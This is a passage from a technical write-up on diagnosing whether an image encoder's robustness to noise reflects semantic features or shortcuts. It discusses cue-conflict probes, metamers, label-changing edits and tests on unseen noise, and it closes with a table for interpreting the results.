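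| Texture matches class when fitting the probe | Accuracy with the same matching, % | Accuracy with a wrong texture, % | Answers that follow the wrong texture, % | Accuracy with texture removed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 57.9 | 56.9 | 4.9 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 84.0 | 50.8 | 18.3 | 65.7 |
| 75% | 91.3 | 44.9 | 29.3 | 62.7 |
| Always | 100.0 | 11.4 | 85.5 | 35.6 |
| Always, degraded pictures | 83.6 | 5.6 | 77.3 | 12.9 |

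The encoders were the same in every row, so the differences came from the probes. At 75 per cent matching, accuracy was 62.7 per cent with the texture removed and 44.9 per cent with a wrong texture. The probe could still identify many of the objects without texture, but a wrong texture often changed its answer. A robustness score can therefore reflect a shortcut learned by the probe, and fitting a new probe on photographs with randomised cues may remove it. The digit-and-photograph experiment by Shi and colleagues gave a similar result for SimSiam, whose representation still contained the photograph's class even though a biased probe did not use it.

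The last row suggests a risk in refitting probes on noisy photographs. The probes still learned the texture when the pictures were degraded, and their accuracy with a wrong texture was even lower than with undegraded pictures. Park and colleagues did not test Gaussian noise specifically. But at high σ the object is also harder to see, while a coarse cue may still be clear, so a refitted probe could rely more on the cue as σ grows. Randomising the cue in both the probe's training photographs and the test photographs shows how accurate a probe on the representation can be without the cue.

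Protection against a shortcut can also be lost quickly. Park and colleagues trained whole networks instead of probes. Networks first trained on data whose textures matched the class 10 per cent of the time were right on 30.5 per cent of examples with a wrong texture. After one more pass through data with highly predictive textures, this fell to 4.7 per cent. An encoder that passes a cue test therefore needs to be tested again after fine-tuning.

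### Detail the encoder has discarded

An encoder can be robust to noise because it discards most of the picture. For example, an encoder that keeps only the average of each 8 × 8 pixel block retains one number in 64. Averaging reduces the noise to an eighth of its original strength, but any change that preserves the averages has no effect on the output. Rearranging the pixels within each block could erase a dog's whiskers or the text on a sign without changing the output vector. Measuring how far the vector drifts under noise can't reveal this loss.

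Real networks have similar blind spots. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* reports that one can change the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture without changing a network's hidden activations. It attributes this partly to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which rewards a correct answer however little of the evidence the network used. Self-supervised encoders train on other losses, so this explanation doesn't apply to them directly. But joint-embedding training also encourages an encoder to discard detail, because it brings together the representations of views that differ in crop, colour or sharpness.

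A model metamer is a synthetic input optimised to produce the same activations as a real input at a chosen layer of a network. Comparing the two inputs shows which differences do not affect the activations at that layer. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the main experiments, which Feather and colleagues published in 2023. They made metamers for more than a dozen image networks and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. People could still recognise some of the metamers from early layers. Metamers from deep layers looked like noise to people, who classified them with near-chance accuracy, even though the network's activations matched those for a real photograph. Two sound networks gave the same result on a task with 793 words.

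These networks treat some images that look like noise to people as equivalent to a dog. But the metamers do not show that the networks ignore everything people see, because many inputs can share one representation and the search method affects which ones a researcher finds. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search and found images much further from the original than metamers are. For the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these images far more accurately than metamers. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. But when it optimised one image for several networks at once, the result could look natural, which suggests that part of a metamer's strangeness is specific to the network used to make it.

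A simpler test for a noise comparison uses pairs of pictures that differ in meaning. The researcher edits a photograph so that its correct label changes, for example by turning a dog into a wolf, and measures the root-mean-square difference between the two pictures. The researcher then adds random noise of the same size to the original and compares how far the noise and the edit each move the encoder's vector. Suppose the normalised drift under noise is 0.10 for encoder A and 0.30 for encoder B, while the drift under the edit is 0.08 for A and 0.90 for B. A drifts a third as far as B under noise, but it responds even less to the change of animal than to the noise. B moves three times as far for the edit as for the noise, as a useful encoder should.

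The edits have to change something the task depends on. An encoder for telling dogs from cats doesn't need to distinguish between two breeds of dog. Even a small change in the representation can be enough for a probe to detect an edit if it lies along the probe's weights, so the researcher should check whether a refitted probe can separate the edited pictures from the originals. If it can't, the encoder has either lost the difference or stored it in a nonlinear form.

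### Adaptation to the training noise

An encoder trained on one kind of noise may learn to remove that kind and little else. Readers can suspect this if they know the training noise, but confirming it requires testing the encoder on kinds of noise it has not seen.

The classifier that Yin and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise also improved on other corruptions. Its accuracy rose from 57 to 80 per cent under glass blur, from 73 to 90 under pixelation and from 80 to 91 under JPEG compression. These corruptions have little in common with Gaussian noise except that they damage fine detail. Reliance on coarse content explains the gains better than an ability to remove Gaussian noise would, and it also explains the loss of accuracy in fog.

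In another experiment, closer to narrow adaptation, they trained a classifier on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Its accuracy in the strongest fog was 46 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the ordinary classifier. The classifier had become more robust to added low-frequency patterns but not to fog, so training on noise with the same spectrum as a corruption does not guarantee robustness to it.

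Training on many kinds of corruption transfers better. Yin and colleagues also trained classifiers on all the available corruptions but one, then tested them on the one left out. These classifiers were more accurate than the ordinary classifier on 12 of 13 corruptions. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 68 to 93 per cent, but the training had included speckle and impulse noise, which look similar. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0 to 90.6 per cent, although it had less room to improve. Leaving out one corruption is therefore a weak test of robustness to unseen noise when the training includes similar ones.

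A stronger test leaves a whole group of corruptions, such as all kinds of blur, out of training and varies the properties that an encoder could have adapted to. For an encoder trained on independent Gaussian noise, the researcher could test non-Gaussian noise with the same σ, then Gaussian noise with the same σ that is correlated across pixels. A drop in performance on the non-Gaussian noise suggests that the encoder adapted to the shape of the Gaussian distribution, while a drop only on the correlated noise suggests that it relied on averaging over pixels.

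### Coarse features can be meaningful

An encoder can rely on coarse or simple features without using a shortcut. The red of a sunset, the layout of a beach and the outline of a dog all survive blurring, and all can be part of what the picture depicts. In the study by Burgert and colleagues, models for medical images relied more on colour and models for satellite images more on texture, and either could be the right evidence in its field. The low-pass control shows only that the coarse content is enough to predict the label. A test that changes the surroundings or lighting is needed to show whether the link between that content and the label is accidental.

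A frequency shortcut may also be harmless. Wang and colleagues found that such shortcuts were associated with good performance on both familiar and shifted data, as long as they didn't keep the model from learning other features. An encoder that uses the dog when it is visible and the lawn when the dog is hidden could be more useful than one that never uses the lawn.

In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues reported that networks trained to resist adversarial changes learn features that look meaningful to people. The metamer experiments support this, because adversarial training did more than any other method tried to make metamers recognisable, though it did not close the gap with human vision. Yin and colleagues suggest that the features look meaningful because adversarial training favours low frequencies, and images built from low frequencies tend to look more natural. Networks with such features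 may also lose information, since Jacobsen found that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more likely to miss changes of true class. Natural-looking features are therefore weak evidence that an encoder avoids shortcuts, and it still needs the test with edited pictures.

There is good evidence that a preference for shape is not enough to make a network robust. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) compared training on stylised images, which replace the original texture with that of a painting, with training on edge maps, which keep only outlines. Both increased the use of shape. Stylised images also improved robustness to corruptions, but edge maps did not do so consistently. The paper suggests that stylising helps because it acts as data augmentation, and that the stronger preference for shape is a by-product. It remains open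 whether shape helps in combination with varied training, so a high score in a cue-conflict test can't replace a test with noise.

### Reading the tests together

No single test separates all these explanations, because they overlap. For example, training with Gaussian noise can make an encoder rely on coarse content, which may include an accidental background. The table applies when the encoder scores high at the noise level of interest and the researcher ran every test at that level.

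| Pattern of results | Most likely reading | Check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising the cue brings accuracy close to chance, and removing it does too | The score depends on the cue, and the probe finds little else to use | Refit the probe on photographs with random cues |
| A wrong cue lowers accuracy sharply, but removing the cue does not | Object information is present, and the cue overrides it | See whether a refitted probe still follows the cue |
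| Randomising the cue hurts the old probe but not one fitted with random cues | The shortcut is in the probe, not the encoder | Use new photographs for the second test |
| Background-only accuracy is high, but swapping backgrounds changes little | The encoder retains the background, and the classifier hardly uses it | Repeat the swap at higher noise |
| Block averages score as well as the encoder, and low-frequency noise removes its lead | The robustness comes from coarse content | Change colours, lighting and surroundings to see whether the content is semantic |
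| Drift is low, and edits that change the label barely move the representation | The encoder has discarded relevant detail | Fit a probe to separate edited pictures from originals |
| Accuracy is high on the training noise and low on unseen noise with a similar spectrum | The encoder has adapted to its training noise | Test several unseen kinds, matched for strength |
| Accuracy holds with random cues and unseen noise, and edits move the representation more than noise does | Semantic features are the best explanation so far | Include an encoder with a planted shortcut to confirm that the tests can detect one |
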